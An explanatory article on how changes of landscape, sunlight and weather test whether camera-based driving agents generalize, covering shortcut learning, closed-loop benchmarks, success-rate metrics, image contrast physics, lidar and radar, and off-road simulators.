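# Landscape, light and weather variation as a test of generalization in driving agents

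## What does a change of scenery test in a driving agent?

A driving agent is a program that turns sensor input, here mainly camera images, into steering, throttle and braking. Most agents in current research learn this from recordings of human or expert driving, each made in a particular place and in particular weather. An agent may have learned to recognize roads and obstacles in general, or only as they looked in the recordings. A test under the same conditions will usually miss the difference, so researchers test trained agents in scenes that look different, such as a desert, a snowfield or the same street at dusk.

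An early example comes from ALVINN, a small neural network that Dean Pomerleau built around 1990 as a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon University. It steered a converted van using a coarse camera image of the road ahead. After training on about four minutes of human driving, it drove the van at up to 55 miles per hour. In *Neural Network Perception for Mobile Robot Guidance* (1992), Pomerleau describes training one such network on a stretch of highway with grass along its left side, then testing it on 180 new images, 32 of which had a guardrail in place of the grass. The steering error on those 32 images was more than double the average. He wrote that the network would have driven off the road and crashed if it had been steering there by itself.

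Pomerleau could see why in the network's weights. When the van drifts left, the dark triangle of grass in the upper left corner of the image grows, so its size is a very good guide to how far to steer right. The network gave most weight to the corners of the image and little to the centre and bottom, where the road was. Pomerleau tried a common remedy, adding random speckle to the training images, but this made matters worse because the speckle hid the thin lane markings and left the big patch of grass as the only clear feature. Scientific American's *Can We Open the Black Box of AI?* recounts a similar failure on the road in 1991, when his vehicle swerved at a bridge, where the grassy roadside stopped, and he had to grab the wheel.

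### How a policy comes to rely on the wrong cue

ALVINN was an early end-to-end policy, meaning a driving agent trained as one network from images to controls or a planned path. The basic method has changed little since. *CARLA* (Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues, 2017), which introduced the simulator that is now standard in driving research, collected about 14 hours of human driving. Each record held a camera image, a command such as "turn left at the next intersection", and the driver's action. The network learned to predict the action from the image and the command, a method called imitation learning.

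What "learned" means here is quite narrow. Mallak and Maalouf (2026), in *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number*, give the quantity that training reduces in their own agents:

L = λ_θ · MSE(θ, θ̂) + λ_g · MSE(g, ĝ)

Here θ and g are the recorded steering angle and throttle, θ̂ and ĝ are the network's predictions, MSE is the mean squared difference between predicted and recorded values, and the λs are fixed weights. The loss falls whenever the predicted controls come closer to the recorded ones, regardless of which parts of the image the network used. If grass borders the road in every training image, a network that detects grass can therefore do as well as one that detects the road.

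Fixing this requires footage from places without grass, because more footage from the same green county will not help. *Physics-Grounded Causal Auditing of End-to-End Driving Planners* (2026) makes the strong claim that when a feature accompanies the true cause in every training environment, the statistics of the training data cannot separate the two.

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gave the general problem its usual name, defining a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails under more demanding conditions. Its best-known example is an image classifier that recognises cows on pasture but misses them on a beach, because it had learned to use grass to predict "cow". The paper also describes a toy version in which the training pictures always had stars at the top right or bottom left and moons in the other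 two corners. A standard network sorted new pictures of the same kind very well, but did no better than guessing once the shapes changed places, because it had learned position and ignored shape. Sorting by position and sorting by shape give the same answers on the original kind of picture, so no score on those pictures could have shown which rule the network was using.

Larger modern agents have the same weakness. *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) tested seven recent driving models in CARLA on altered versions of familiar situations. One of them, PlanT 2.0, drove around roadworks with a perfect score. Its score fell to zero when the traffic cones were removed and the large construction warning was left standing, because it had used the cones as its cue to go around. Perception errors can't explain the failure, since PlanT 2.0 receives the true positions of objects directly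 from the simulator.

### Appearance, geometry and grip

Suppose an agent trained on dark asphalt between green verges is tested on a pale track across sand, and drives off it. A new place usually changes more than colour, so the unfamiliar colours may not be the cause.

A change of scenery alters appearance, meaning hue, texture, brightness, shadow and the contrast between the track and its surroundings. It may also change scene geometry, which is the layout of the road, terrain and objects, regardless of their colour or lighting. The new track could be narrower than the old road, bend more sharply, or run over dunes that hide what comes next. Vehicle dynamics, the way the car responds to a given command, may change too. Only the change in appearance is a purely visual shift, meaning a change in how scenes look between training and test.

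Low grip alone can cause a crash. On level ground, a car braking as hard as the surface allows stops in a distance of v²/(2μg), where v is its speed, μ the friction coefficient between tyre and surface, and g the acceleration of gravity. At 50 km/h, this is about 12 metres with μ = 0.8, a typical figure for dry asphalt, and about 49 metres with μ = 0.2, a realistic figure for packed snow. An agent that recognised everything in a snowfield perfectly, but braked when it had learned to on dry asphalt, would still slide into the obstacle, and it would be a mistake to score that as a failure of vision.

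The CARLA experiments show how easily the causes of a drop in performance get mixed up. Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained their imitation agent in one simulated town and tested it there and in a second, unfamiliar town. Without traffic, it reached 86% of its destinations in the familiar town and 40% in the new one. The new town has different textures, 3D models and streets, so we can't tell from these results how much of the drop came from appearance. The 2021 off-road benchmark of Han, Park and Kim, which includes forests, plateaus, deserts and snowfields, has the same problem. Later experimenters therefore change a scene's appearance while keeping its geometry fixed.

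### Familiar and unfamiliar conditions

Researchers call test conditions in-distribution when they resemble the training conditions, and out-of-distribution when they differ from them in some stated way. The difference has to be stated because no two drives are identical.

Mallak and Maalouf describe a driving environment by five factors: scene type (rural or urban), season, weather (dry, rain or snow), time of day (day or night), and the other agents present (cars or animals). That makes 2 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 96 combinations. They then count the factors on which a test differs from training and call this number k. For an agent trained on rural roads on dry summer days, the same kind of road at night is a shift with k = 1, and at night in the rain it is k = 2. However, k doesn't measure difficulty. A move from rural to urban counts as one factor but changes the layout as well as the appearance.

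A held-out condition is a landscape, light or weather kept out of training and used only for testing. Held-out conditions vary in how much they differ from the training conditions. In the CARLA study, the training weather included clear sunset and daytime rain, and one of the two held-out settings was soft rain at sunset. The agent had trained in rain and at sunset, but never in both together. Its success rate on the same task fell only from 86% to 84%, which is little evidence of how it would perform in a sandstorm.

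A held-out condition also has to leave the task solvable. Geirhos and colleagues say that a good out-of-distribution test should have a well-defined intended solution, and they point out that a network trained on photographs has no solvable problem when tested on white noise. The driving equivalent would be snowfall so dense that the image shows no trace of the road.

### Whether mistakes can build up

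Pomerleau's guardrail comparison was an open-loop test, meaning that the network's output was scored against recorded data and had no effect on the next image. In a closed-loop test, the agent's actions determine the next image, so errors can build up. *Comfortably Stuck* (2026) calls closed-loop evaluation the more faithful measure of driving quality and notes that it is confined to simulation for safety reasons. The default closed-loop benchmark is now Bench2Drive, a set of 220 short routes in the CARLA simulator.

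Open-loop and closed-loop tests disagree because open-loop evaluation scores a policy in situations an expert reached, while closed-loop evaluation scores it in situations it gets itself into (*Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, 2026). In *LaWanle*, Gao, Gao and colleagues (2026) measured the difference on one model at junctions. The model's plan left a 1 m corridor around the human driver's path in 2–3% of frames when it started from positions on that path, and in 12% when it started from positions the model had reached by itself.

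On NAVSIM, a popular benchmark that scores short plans made from recorded scenes, four leading models planned 86–95% of turns successfully. In closed loop, the same four passed between 9% and 68%, depending on the model and the simulator, even though the rule for passing was more lenient. Rotating the car by only 4° as it entered the junction made three models fail a fifth to a third of the turns they otherwise passed. A desert landscape that adds a few degrees of steering error could therefore look harmless in open loop but send the car off the road in closed loop.

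Some open-loop scores do track closed-loop driving. In *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found no significant relation between closed-loop driving and the older open-loop measure, the distance between planned and recorded paths (a rank correlation of −0.36 over seven methods). But NAVSIM's composite score, which accounts for collisions, road edges and progress, ranked eight methods in nearly the same order as Bench2Drive did, with a correlation of 0.90. Such a score helps in choosing between agents, but it doesn't establish that even the best of them can handle a basic maneuver such as a turn.

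A steady score under changed scenery is evidence of robustness only if the benchmark requires the agent to see. *Driving on Memory* (Löwens, Funke and Condurache, 2026) replaced a planner's camera images with stored features from earlier drives at the same location. The planner still received its position, speed and acceleration, and it scored 91.1 on NAVSIM, against 93.7 with cameras. Turning every scene into a snowfield would not change the camera-less version's score, which would look like robustness. On Bench2Drive, the same substitution lowered the score far more.

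### Success rates and the size of the gap

The most common headline number is the success rate, the share of test drives completed under the benchmark's rules, which vary widely. In the 2017 CARLA study, a drive succeeded if the agent reached its goal within a time budget, and collisions were logged but did not count as failures. Bench2Drive counts only routes completed without any infraction. Mallak and Maalouf count a drive as successful if it lasts 200 simulator steps without a terminating event, which is under seven seconds of driving at 30 frames per second. Success rates under these three definitions are not comparable.

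Route completion is the share of the route (or, for Mallak and Maalouf, of the 200 steps) that the agent covers before the drive ends. Bench2Drive multiplies it by a penalty factor for each infraction to get a driving score. If an agent finishes its route but hits a car (penalty factor 0.60) and runs a red light (0.70), its route completion is 100% and its driving score for that route is 100 × 0.60 × 0.70 = 42, but the route counts as a failure in the success rate.

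The generalization gap is the difference between an agent's score in familiar and in unfamiliar conditions. Authors report it in two ways, often with the same percent sign:

absolute drop = familiar score − unfamiliar score

relative drop = absolute drop ÷ familiar score

SimLingo, one of the models in *Fail2Drive*, succeeded on 79.3% of familiar routes and 55.0% of altered ones. That is a drop of 24.3 percentage points, or 30.6% in relative terms (24.3 ÷ 79.3). The abstract's "average success-rate drop of 22.8%" is also relative. The seven models lost about 15 percentage points on average, so reading 22.8% as points overstates the drop by about half.

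The choice can even reverse a ranking:

| Model | Familiar routes | Altered routes | Absolute drop | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 36.3% | 27.6% | 8.7 points | 24.0% |
| TransFuser++ | 78.5% | 61.1% | 17.4 points | 22.2% |

UniAD loses about half as many points as TransFuser++ but a slightly larger share of its original score, and on the altered routes it succeeds less than half as often. A weak agent has little to lose, so a gap is close to useless without the two scores behind it. In an extreme case from Mallak and Maalouf's results, a model that used 16 video frames at a time went from 61.0% to 60.5% when one factor changed. Its single-frame counterpart fell from 100% to 63.3% and still scored higher.

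### What a pass is worth

If the agent from the green county crosses the desert without trouble, in closed loop and on a benchmark that requires vision, then it did not need green verges or dark asphalt to stay on the road. That result is informative, and Pomerleau's network would not have achieved it.

A held-out landscape reveals only the shortcuts that stop working there. If the sand track is pale and the scrub beside it dark, an agent that follows any strong boundary between light and dark will pass, but it may follow the edge of a shadow somewhere else. Robustness to one visual change also may not extend to another. In *Fail2Drive*, TransFuser++ still stopped correctly at stop signs with altered textures, but it repeatedly hit unfamiliar obstacles in plain view of its camera and laser scanner. And if the simulator gave the sand the same grip as asphalt, passing the test is no evidence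 that the agent can brake properly in real sand.

An agent may also fail in a new place simply because the place is harder to drive. Gerstenecker and colleagues tested this by running a rule-based driver, with full access to the simulator's data, over the same routes. It succeeded on 97.0% of the familiar routes and 95.3% of the altered ones, so the difficulty of the altered routes explains very little of the learned models' drop in performance.

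## How do landscape, sunlight and weather change the camera image?

A camera measures the light that arrives at its sensor. For a matte surface such as asphalt or sand, the amount depends on how much light falls on the surface and on its reflectance, the share of that light it sends back:

light from the surface ∝ reflectance × incoming light

The camera's exposure settings (shutter time, lens opening and electronic gain) scale the brightness that the sensor records, up to a fixed maximum. This happens separately for red, green and blue, so orange light makes a grey road look orange.

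A pixel's value alone can't show whether a surface is dark or poorly lit. For example, sand that reflects 28% of the light reaching it, in shade that receives a fifth of full sunlight, would look darker in the image than sunlit asphalt that reflects 7.5%, because 28 × 0.2 = 5.6.

Sensors also have a limited dynamic range, the span between the darkest and brightest light they can record in one exposure. Sunlit snow that reflects 85% of the light reaching it can send back about 57 times as much light as shaded asphalt. An ordinary image has 256 brightness levels per colour. If the camera stores brightness proportionally and places the snow at the top of the scale, the shaded asphalt is recorded at level 4 or 5, and a crack or a dark animal on it differs by only a level or two. A longer exposure makes the asphalt readable but clips the snow, so every pixel above the maximum gets the same value.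 Many cameras stretch the dark tones or combine several exposures, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

### Contrast between the road and its verge

Whether a road stands out depends on how its reflectance a compares with the reflectance b of the ground beside it. A common measure is

contrast = (a − b) / (a + b)

The result is negative if the road is darker than the verge, positive if the road is lighter, and zero if they match. When the same light falls on both, its brightness cancels out of the fraction, so dimmer light alone doesn't change the contrast.

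The University of Bremen's *Remote sensing of NO2* lists approximate reflectances of 5–10% for a blacktop road, 5–15% for coniferous forest, 15–25% for grassland, 20–35% for sand and 75–95% for fresh snow. The midpoints of these ranges give the following contrasts:

| Road surface | Beside the road | Contrast |
|---|---|---|
| Asphalt (7.5%) | Fresh snow (85%) | −0.84 |
| Asphalt | Sand (27.5%) | −0.57 |
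| Asphalt | Grassland (20%) | −0.45 |
| Asphalt | Conifers (10%) | −0.14 |
| Sand | Sand | 0 |
| Sand | Grassland | +0.16 |
| Sand | Conifers | +0.47 |
| Fresh snow | Fresh snow | 0 |
| Fresh snow | Conifers | +0.79 |

An agent trained on the first three kinds of road could do well by steering along the dark strip. On a sandy track through a pine wood, it would drive into the trees if it followed the same rule.

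Reflectance varies considerably around these midpoints. CIRA's *Visible Channel*, from an atmospheric research institute at Colorado State University, gives 35–45% for dry sand, a range that starts where Bremen's ends. *Evidence-based guidance on reflective pavement for urban heat mitigation in Arizona* reports that an ordinary asphalt street in Phoenix reflected 12–13% of all sunlight, which would halve the contrast with grassland to about −0.23. Other streets in the city had a reflective coating, and their average reflectance in visible light fell from 26% to 18% over seven months. Beside grassland at 20%, such a street would start out lighter than the grass and end up slightly darker.

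It is uncertain even whether asphalt or grass looks brighter to a camera. According to *On the detectability of adjacency effects in ocean color remote sensing*, green plants reflect little visible light and a lot of near-infrared, which most colour cameras filter out. CIRA's table covers the whole range of reflected sunlight and gives the same 15–25% for grass as Bremen's, so both figures probably include infrared and overstate how bright grass looks to a camera. Grass was the dark part of Pomerleau's highway images.

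### Deserts and snowfields

When a sand track crosses sand, the road and its surroundings are the same material, so no exposure setting can create contrast between them. Colour doesn't help much either. Chebolu (2026), in *DesertFormer*, trained a network to label terrain in desert photographs and found that sandy ground, dried grass and rocky debris have nearly identical hue and saturation in bright sun. Chebolu suggests that telling them apart will take depth measurements or several successive frames. Lieb, Lookingbill and Thrun, in *Adaptive Road Following using Self-Supervised Learning and Reverse Optical Flow*, wrote that most road-following programs of their time assumed some visual or structural cue that only the road has, which made them poorly suited to desert tracks.

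Where colours and textures hardly vary, features of the landscape differ mostly in shape. *Vision-Based Perception for Autonomous Vehicles in Off-Road Environment Using Deep Learning* (2025) describes such a landscape, a 3 km unpaved test track that researchers built to resemble an open-pit mine. They marked its limits with pickets and earth banks 50 cm or 1 m high. A bank of the same soil as the track shows up in the image mainly through its shading and shadow, so it can almost disappear under an overcast sky.

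In deserts, sand also blurs the edges of paved roads. *Spectral reflectance and emissivity of man-made surfaces contaminated with environmental effects* (2008) presents measurements of asphalt and concrete covered with varying amounts of sand and water. Reflectance changed in proportion to the covered area for some materials and wavelengths, and less regularly for others. If the change is proportional, asphalt half covered in sand reflects 17.5%, and its contrast with the desert shrinks from −0.57 to −0.22. A dry stream bed can also look like a track, and old wheel ruts may lead away from the current one. Over hot asphalt, a mirage of the sky looks like standing water.

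As snow cover increases, the contrast between the road and its surroundings first grows and then disappears. *SnowyLane* (Gamerdinger, Wetzel and colleagues, 2025) uses the CARLA simulator to make images of German rural roads at three levels of snow cover. At the lowest level, the surroundings are white but the road is wet and dark with visible markings, so it stands out more than it would between summer fields. At the medium level, snow hides part of the edge markings, and earlier vehicles have left tracks where the snow is thinner. At the highest level, neither asphalt nor markings are visible. A benchmark that groups all three levels under "snow" therefore averages results from very different problems.

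Tyre tracks in snow are an ambiguous guide because they are long dark lines that converge towards the horizon, much like lane edges, but go wherever the last driver went. They are also faint. Bremen's table gives a reflectance of 40–60% for old snow, and if packed snow in a track is similar, its contrast with fresh snow is about −0.26. If the camera adjusts to a dark forest and overexposes the snow, so that everything above 40% reflectance comes out white, the tracks and the fresh snow get the same pixel value.

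Gamerdinger and colleagues turn to roadside posts instead, which on German rural roads stand 0.5 m outside the lane markings. The number of lanes then follows from the distance between the left and right posts:

lanes = (distance between posts − 1 m) / lane width

Posts 8 m apart leave room for two lanes of the standard 3.5 m width. This estimate works on a road under deep snow, but not on an open snowfield, where there are no posts.

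An earlier method for snowy forest roads used the verge instead. It assumed that vegetation keeps the ground beside the road visibly free of snow, so that the road is the bright strip, as in the last row of the table. Gamerdinger and colleagues object that this assumption limits the method's use on real roads, where the verge is often as white as the road.

### Forests and plateaus

*Autonomous Driving in Unstructured Environments* (Min, Si and colleagues, 2024) surveys more than 250 papers on driving away from well-marked roads. According to the survey, grassland, desert, forest and mountain environments differ greatly in their terrain and features. A recurring difficulty is that natural objects have fuzzy boundaries and objects of the same kind can look completely different. Grass, for example, may be short and green in one place and tall and yellow in another, and it can grow in the middle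 of the track as well as beside it.

Forests add strong patterns of light and shadow. If a shadow again receives a fifth of full sunlight, the contrast between the sunlit and shaded parts of a uniform road is (1 − 0.2) / (1 + 0.2) = 0.67, stronger than the contrast between asphalt and grass in the table. A trunk's shadow can therefore be the sharpest line in the image, while the edge of the track, under leaf litter, is among the weakest. Small patches of sunlight between the shadows can look like pale stones or worn paint. The shadows and patches move as the sun moves and the branches sway.

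Shade can also make the road brighter than the verge, reversing their usual order. If the asphalt is in sun but trees shade the grass beside it, the grass reflects only 20 × 0.2 = 4 units of light, compared with the road's 7.5. The contrast changes from −0.45 to +0.30, although neither material has changed.

Trees also block the view of the road ahead. On a bend with a radius of 50 m and trees 4 m inside the vehicle's path, the line of sight along the road is only about 40 m. Brightening the image won't lengthen it, because the scene's geometry sets the limit.

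On a plateau, the view is open and the horizon is long and nearly level, but there may be few trees, poles or buildings to show how far away things are or how fast the vehicle is moving. *ZeroVO* (Lai, Yin and Ohn-Bar, 2025), a paper on estimating a vehicle's motion from images, notes that map-building methods can fail where a scene has few distinctive features or repeats the same texture. A gravel plain can have both problems. Shadows are also darker on high plateaus. At 4,000 m there is only about 60% as much air above the road as at sea level, so less sunlight scatters into the shade and the sky overhead is darker.

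Drop-offs are the most dangerous feature, because the image may hardly show them. If a camera is 1.5 m above the ground and 20 m from the edge of a 3 m drop, the line of sight that just clears the edge falls 1.5 m every 20 m, so it meets the lower ground 40 m beyond the edge. In the image, ground at 20 m therefore directly touches ground at 60 m. If both are the same pale gravel in the same light, there may be no visible line between them, and an agent that treats continuous texture as drivable would continue over the edge. A road along an embankment has the same problem, but a kerb, markings or a barrier usually give a warning there.

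### The height and direction of the sun

On level ground, an object of height h casts a shadow of length

length = h / tan(α)

where α is the sun's angle above the horizon. A 10 m tree casts a shadow of about 6 m with the sun at 60°, 17 m at 30° and 57 m at 10°. At midday in summer the shadows of roadside trees may end on the verge. Early or late in the day they can cross the whole road and lie in stripes over it, or run along it if the sun is straight ahead or behind. An agent trained around noon has seen the same trees and the same road, but few of these patterns.

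The sun's height also changes how bright upright objects are compared with the ground. A surface receives direct sunlight in proportion to the cosine of the angle between the sun's rays and a line perpendicular to the surface. With the sun at 10° and directly behind the car, the level road receives 17% of the full beam, while the upright back of a lorry ahead receives 98%. If the lorry and road have the same reflectance, the lorry looks almost six times as bright. With the sun at 60°, the road receives 87% and the lorry 50%, so the lorry looks darker. Light from the sky reduces both differences, but an agent still can't rely on obstacles being brighter or darker than the road.

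When the car faces the sun, the sides of objects facing the camera are in shade and may become silhouettes. The University of Bremen's page shows the effect in photographs of a black spruce forest in Canada. With the sun behind the photographer, a bright spot appears where the trees hide their own shadows. When the photographer faces the sun, the centres of the trees are dark and light shines through the edges of their crowns. Two drives along the same forest road at the same time can differ this much if they go in opposite directions, so a test that reports the time of day but not the direction of travel does not fully describe the lighting.

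Driving into the sun also causes glare, because the lens scatters some sunlight across the whole image. This stray light adds the same brightness to the road and the verge, so the difference between them stays the same but becomes a smaller part of the total. If the glare adds as much brightness everywhere as sunlit grassland has by itself, the contrast between asphalt and grass shrinks from −0.45 to about −0.19.

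A low sun also changes the colours in the image. At 10° above the horizon, sunlight passes through more than five times as much air as from directly overhead. Air scatters blue light more strongly than red, so the direct light arrives yellow or orange, while shaded areas receive mostly blue light from the sky. A grey road can therefore look orange in sunlight and bluish in shade. Cameras correct the overall colour of an image, but one correction can't suit both the sunlit and shaded parts.

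A uniformly overcast sky removes most of these effects. Light comes from all directions, so hard shadows and strong backlighting disappear. This is often the easiest light for asphalt between fields, but it is probably among the hardest where shading is the main cue, such as on dunes or the mine-like test track.

### Fog and dust

Fog weakens contrast with distance. Droplets scatter some of the light from an object out of the camera's line of sight and scatter daylight into it, so distant things fade into a pale grey. Koschmieder's law describes the result for an object seen against the horizon:

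C(d) = C₀ · exp(−βd)

C₀ is the object's contrast at close range, d its distance, and β a measure of the fog's density. Visibility V is usually defined as the distance at which a black object keeps 2% of its contrast. Since exp(−βV) = 0.02, β is about 3.9/V. At a visibility of 100 m, an object keeps 68% of its contrast at 10 m, 38% at 25 m and 14% at 50 m. Meteorologists speak of fog when visibility falls below 1 km, and at 1 km an object 50 m away keeps 82% of its contrast. Results from a test in fog are therefore hard to interpret unless the visibility is reported.

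The road and verge lose more contrast than the law's 14% suggests. The difference in their brightness shrinks to 14% at 50 m, but the fog also adds light to both. If the fog is as bright as a surface that reflects half of the daylight, asphalt has a brightness of 44.0 and grassland 45.8 on the same scale, and their contrast drops from −0.45 to −0.02. An agent may therefore see the road just in front of the bonnet clearly while the bend ahead is practically invisible.

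Dust from another vehicle or a sandstorm fades the scene similarly, but it adds brownish light and is much less even. A dust cloud can hide the car that raised it while the hills beyond it stay visible. The simple formula doesn't apply to such a cloud because it assumes the same density all along the line of sight.

An image filter needs the distance of each pixel to reproduce the main feature of fog, a clear foreground with a vanishing background. *Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems* (Lambertenghi, Leonhard and Stocco, 2025) identifies 38 types of image alteration used to test driving systems and describes the fog type as a reduction in contrast and saturation. A filter that makes this reduction without using distance may still be a useful stress test, but success under it is weak evidence of performance in real fog.

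### Rain, falling snow, night and a dirty lens

Rain has opposite effects on different roads. It darkens porous surfaces, which can make a dirt road easier to see after a shower. Bremen's table lists a reflectance of 13% for dry dark soil and 8% for wet. If the grass stays the same, this change doubles the contrast between a soil track and grassland, from −0.21 to −0.43.

Water on smooth asphalt reflects like a mirror. Bremen lists water as reflecting 2–10% of sunlight under a high sun and 10–100% under a low one, so a wet road facing a low sun can change from the darkest part of the scene to the brightest. The road also shows upside-down images of cars, trees and traffic lights. These reflections can hide lane markings, and the bright streak below a lamp may look like a lane marking. Unlike paint, reflections shift across the road as the camera moves, so an agent can use several frames to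 tell them apart, though a single frame may not contain enough information.

Falling snow and snow on the ground are separate problems, although test descriptions often use one word for both. Flakes close to the lens appear as large pale spots or streaks, and those further away reduce contrast much as fog does. The snow effect in Lambertenghi and colleagues' catalogue simulates snow crystals. Adding crystals to a picture of a clear road doesn't cover the road or its markings, so it doesn't test whether an agent can drive when snow on the ground hides them.

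At night, the main light source is the car's own headlights, which move with the car and light the scene from close to the camera's direction. Their light spreads out, so an object 40 m ahead receives about a quarter as much as it would at 20 m. Beyond the beam, the verge and the horizon may be invisible. Reflective paint and roadside posts send light back towards its source, so they can stand out more than they do by day. Oncoming headlights saturate the image around them, and detail there is lost.

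Low light also makes the image noisier. The number of photons that reach a pixel varies at random by about its square root. A pixel that collects 10,000 photons has about 1% noise, and one that collects 100 has about 10%, enough to hide a faint edge. A longer exposure collects more light but blurs the image, because the car moves farther during it. At 50 km/h, a car travels 1.4 cm in 1/1,000 second and 46 cm in 1/30 second.

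Lai and colleagues found that night and strong reflected light were the hardest conditions for motion estimation, because the model had trouble extracting useful information from the images. They also list water streaks, condensation, scratches and dirt on the lens as problems for such systems in everyday driving. A speck of dirt stays in the same place in every frame while the scene moves behind it, and it appears as a soft smudge because it is so close to the lens. Water drops bend the light and distort whatever is behind them. Condensation and frost blur the whole view. Because these effects come from the lens and not the road, they may last long after the weather clears.

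### Lidar and radar

Many driving agents combine cameras with lidar, which sends out laser pulses and measures distance from the time they take to return. Lidar supplies its own light, so it works at night and is largely unaffected by shadows, low sun and the colour of the ground. A sand bank that is nearly invisible to a camera can show up clearly in lidar data because it is higher than the track. Min and colleagues say that lidar performs robustly in varying light but that its measurements are sparse. At long range, only a few pulses may hit a small obstacle.

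Weather affects lidar differently from cameras. Lidar light crosses the fog twice, out and back, so the fraction that survives is the square of the one-way fraction. For an object 50 m away in fog with 100 m visibility, that is about 2%, if the fog weakens the laser as much as it weakens visible light. Snowflakes and dust can reflect pulses back to the sensor and appear as points in empty air. A wet road reflects many pulses forward, away from the sensor, which leaves gaps where the road should be. When snow covers the road, lidar measures the snow's surface and can't detect the painted lines underneath.

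Automotive radar uses radio waves about 4 mm long, hundreds of times the size of a typical fog droplet. The waves pass through fog and dust with little loss, and radar works without daylight. Its picture is coarse, though, and doesn't show lane markings. Radar can detect a vehicle ahead in thick fog but is little help in finding the edge of a track. Satellite positioning can't always make up for this, because trees and canyon walls block or reflect its signals.

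Sensors can also make up for each other's limits. In *Self-supervised Monocular Road Detection in Desert Terrain*, Dahlkamp, Kaehler and colleagues combined lasers with a camera for the DARPA Grand Challenge, a desert race for driverless vehicles. The lasers could measure only the ground close to the car. The program used them to find a drivable patch there, learned from the camera how that patch looked, and searched for similar ground further ahead. It needed no fixed model of a road's appearance, so it could in principle handle a change from dark gravel to pale sand. Shadows are harder for this approach, because shaded ground beyond the lasers' range may not resemble the sunlit patch in front of the car.

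## Can agents drive through forests, plateaus, deserts and snowfields they have not seen?

The published answer for the driving agents of 2021 is no. It comes from *A New Open-Source Off-Road Environment for Benchmark Generalization of Autonomous Driving* (Han, Park and Kim, 2021), which introduced a simulated world of these four landscapes. Han and colleagues considered existing simulators unsuitable for measuring generalization because their scenes varied little and their conditions were favourable. They built their own with the game engine Unreal Engine and released the code and scenery. A program controls the vehicle through an interface like that of OpenAI Gym, a common standard. The program receives an observation, returns an action and then receives the resulting observation. The test is therefore closed-loop, and the score is the success rate on a set of driving tasks.

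According to the abstract, existing end-to-end methods "lack generalization ability and fail to generalize to unseen environments". The abstract gives no success rates and doesn't describe the agents, their sensors or the split between training and test. The split matters most, because an "unseen environment" could be a desert, for an agent trained only in forests, or another forest with its tracks in different places. An agent that fails in the second forest may have memorised a route, which is a serious fault but has little to do with landscape.

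The benchmark still improved on its predecessor. Park and Kim (2019), in *Hierarchical Imitation Learning for Driving Off Road in Simulated Environment*, trained and tested an agent on a single map with trees, rocks and dirt tracks. The simulator supplied images with every pixel already labelled by object type, so sunlight and soil colour could not affect the agent.

### Why an agent might fail in the desert

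If an agent trained in the forest fails in the desert, the cause could be the colours, the terrain or the grip. Han and colleagues attribute the difficulty of their benchmark to its topography. Gerstenecker and colleagues, who cite the benchmark as a proposal for off-road scenes, object that existing tests of this kind don't show what caused a failure.

Two extra runs would separate look from shape. One sends the agent through the forest terrain painted in desert colours, and the other through the desert terrain painted in forest colours. A pine wood the colour of sand exists nowhere, but a simulator can render it. With the two ordinary runs, this makes four success rates, for which the following numbers are invented:

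| Terrain | Forest colours | Desert colours |
|---|---|---|
| Forest | 90% | 40% |
| Desert | 80% | 30% |

Here the change of colour lowers the score by 50 points on either terrain, and the change of terrain lowers it by 10, so the weakness is mainly visual. If the 40% and the 80% were swapped, the weakness would be mainly with terrain. The agent might also score 85% in both mixed runs but 30% in the real desert, because it can cope with strange colours if trunks line the track, and with dunes if the track is dark, but does badly without either the trunks or the dark track.

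Grip has to stay the same in all four runs, so that a fifth run can change only grip. Training a second agent of the same design in the desert would also help. If that agent succeeds on only 35% of the desert tasks, the first agent's failure is mostly due to the desert's difficulty and only slightly due to its unfamiliarity.

### Soft ground, with perfect perception

The ground alone can greatly reduce a vehicle's success rate, even when the vehicle has an exact map of what lies ahead. *Verti-Bench* (Xu, Pan and colleagues, 2025) tested ten off-road driving systems on 1,000 tasks in 100 simulated environments, each 129 m square. A vehicle succeeds if it gets within 10 m of a goal 120 m away in under a minute. The environments differ in ruggedness, in the number of boulders and trees, and in the ground, which may be rigid (gravel, rock and grass, for example), deformable (snow, mud or sand)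 or a mixture. The systems had the true elevation of the terrain, so none had to recognise anything in an image.

The best two systems succeeded in more than 60% of tasks on rigid ground, but the best success rates on deformable ground were only around 40%. Three systems trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with a numerical reward) stayed below 10%.

One of the ten systems is a simple controller that steers towards a point 10 m ahead on a planned route and holds a speed of 3 m/s. It learned nothing from data, so unfamiliarity can't explain why it did worse on soft ground. A camera-driven agent in a realistic snowfield would face the same difficulty with soft ground, in addition to any trouble with the white scenery.

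Across all tasks, the simple controller succeeded 48.8% of the time, while the three reinforcement-learning policies succeeded between 10.0% and 41.8% of the time. The weakest policy got stuck in about three-quarters of its attempts. None of the learned systems had trained in Verti-Bench, so their scores reflect both the difficulty of the terrain and its unfamiliarity.

Xu and colleagues also ran three of the systems on a real one-tenth-scale robot, and their ranking stayed broadly the same. But each system had only five runs on each of two courses. The courses were made of rocks, foam, grass and wood, so these runs provide little evidence about performance on snow, mud or sand.

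It is hard to build a single simulator that accurately reproduces both how a snowfield looks and how a vehicle moves over it. Xu and colleagues chose Chrono because it models tyres, suspension and soil in detail, and they accept that other simulators produce more realistic images. Chrono is also slow, taking between 0.4 and 1.5 seconds to compute each simulated second. *Verti-WM* (2026) offers a learned substitute that predicts how a vehicle will move over rough ground, but it too takes elevation and terrain type from a supplied map, so a policy trained in it does not practise telling sand from gravel in images.

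### Rally tracks and a mountain road

Training one agent in several landscapes is an older idea. In 2017, Perot, Jaritz and colleagues, in *End-to-End Driving in a Realistic Racing Game with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used three tracks from the rally game WRC6: a snowy one in Sweden (11.6 km), a mountain road in China (13.3 km) and a coast road in Britain (4.6 km). The agent received its speed and a small image, 84 pixels square, and at each step it earned the reward

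R = v(cos α − d)

where v is the car's speed, α the angle between the car and the road, and d the distance from the middle of the road. An earlier reward without d had let cars slide along the guard rail, which runs parallel to the road. This reward has the same gap as the loss in imitation learning. It is high whenever the car is fast, straight and central, whichever visual cue kept it there.

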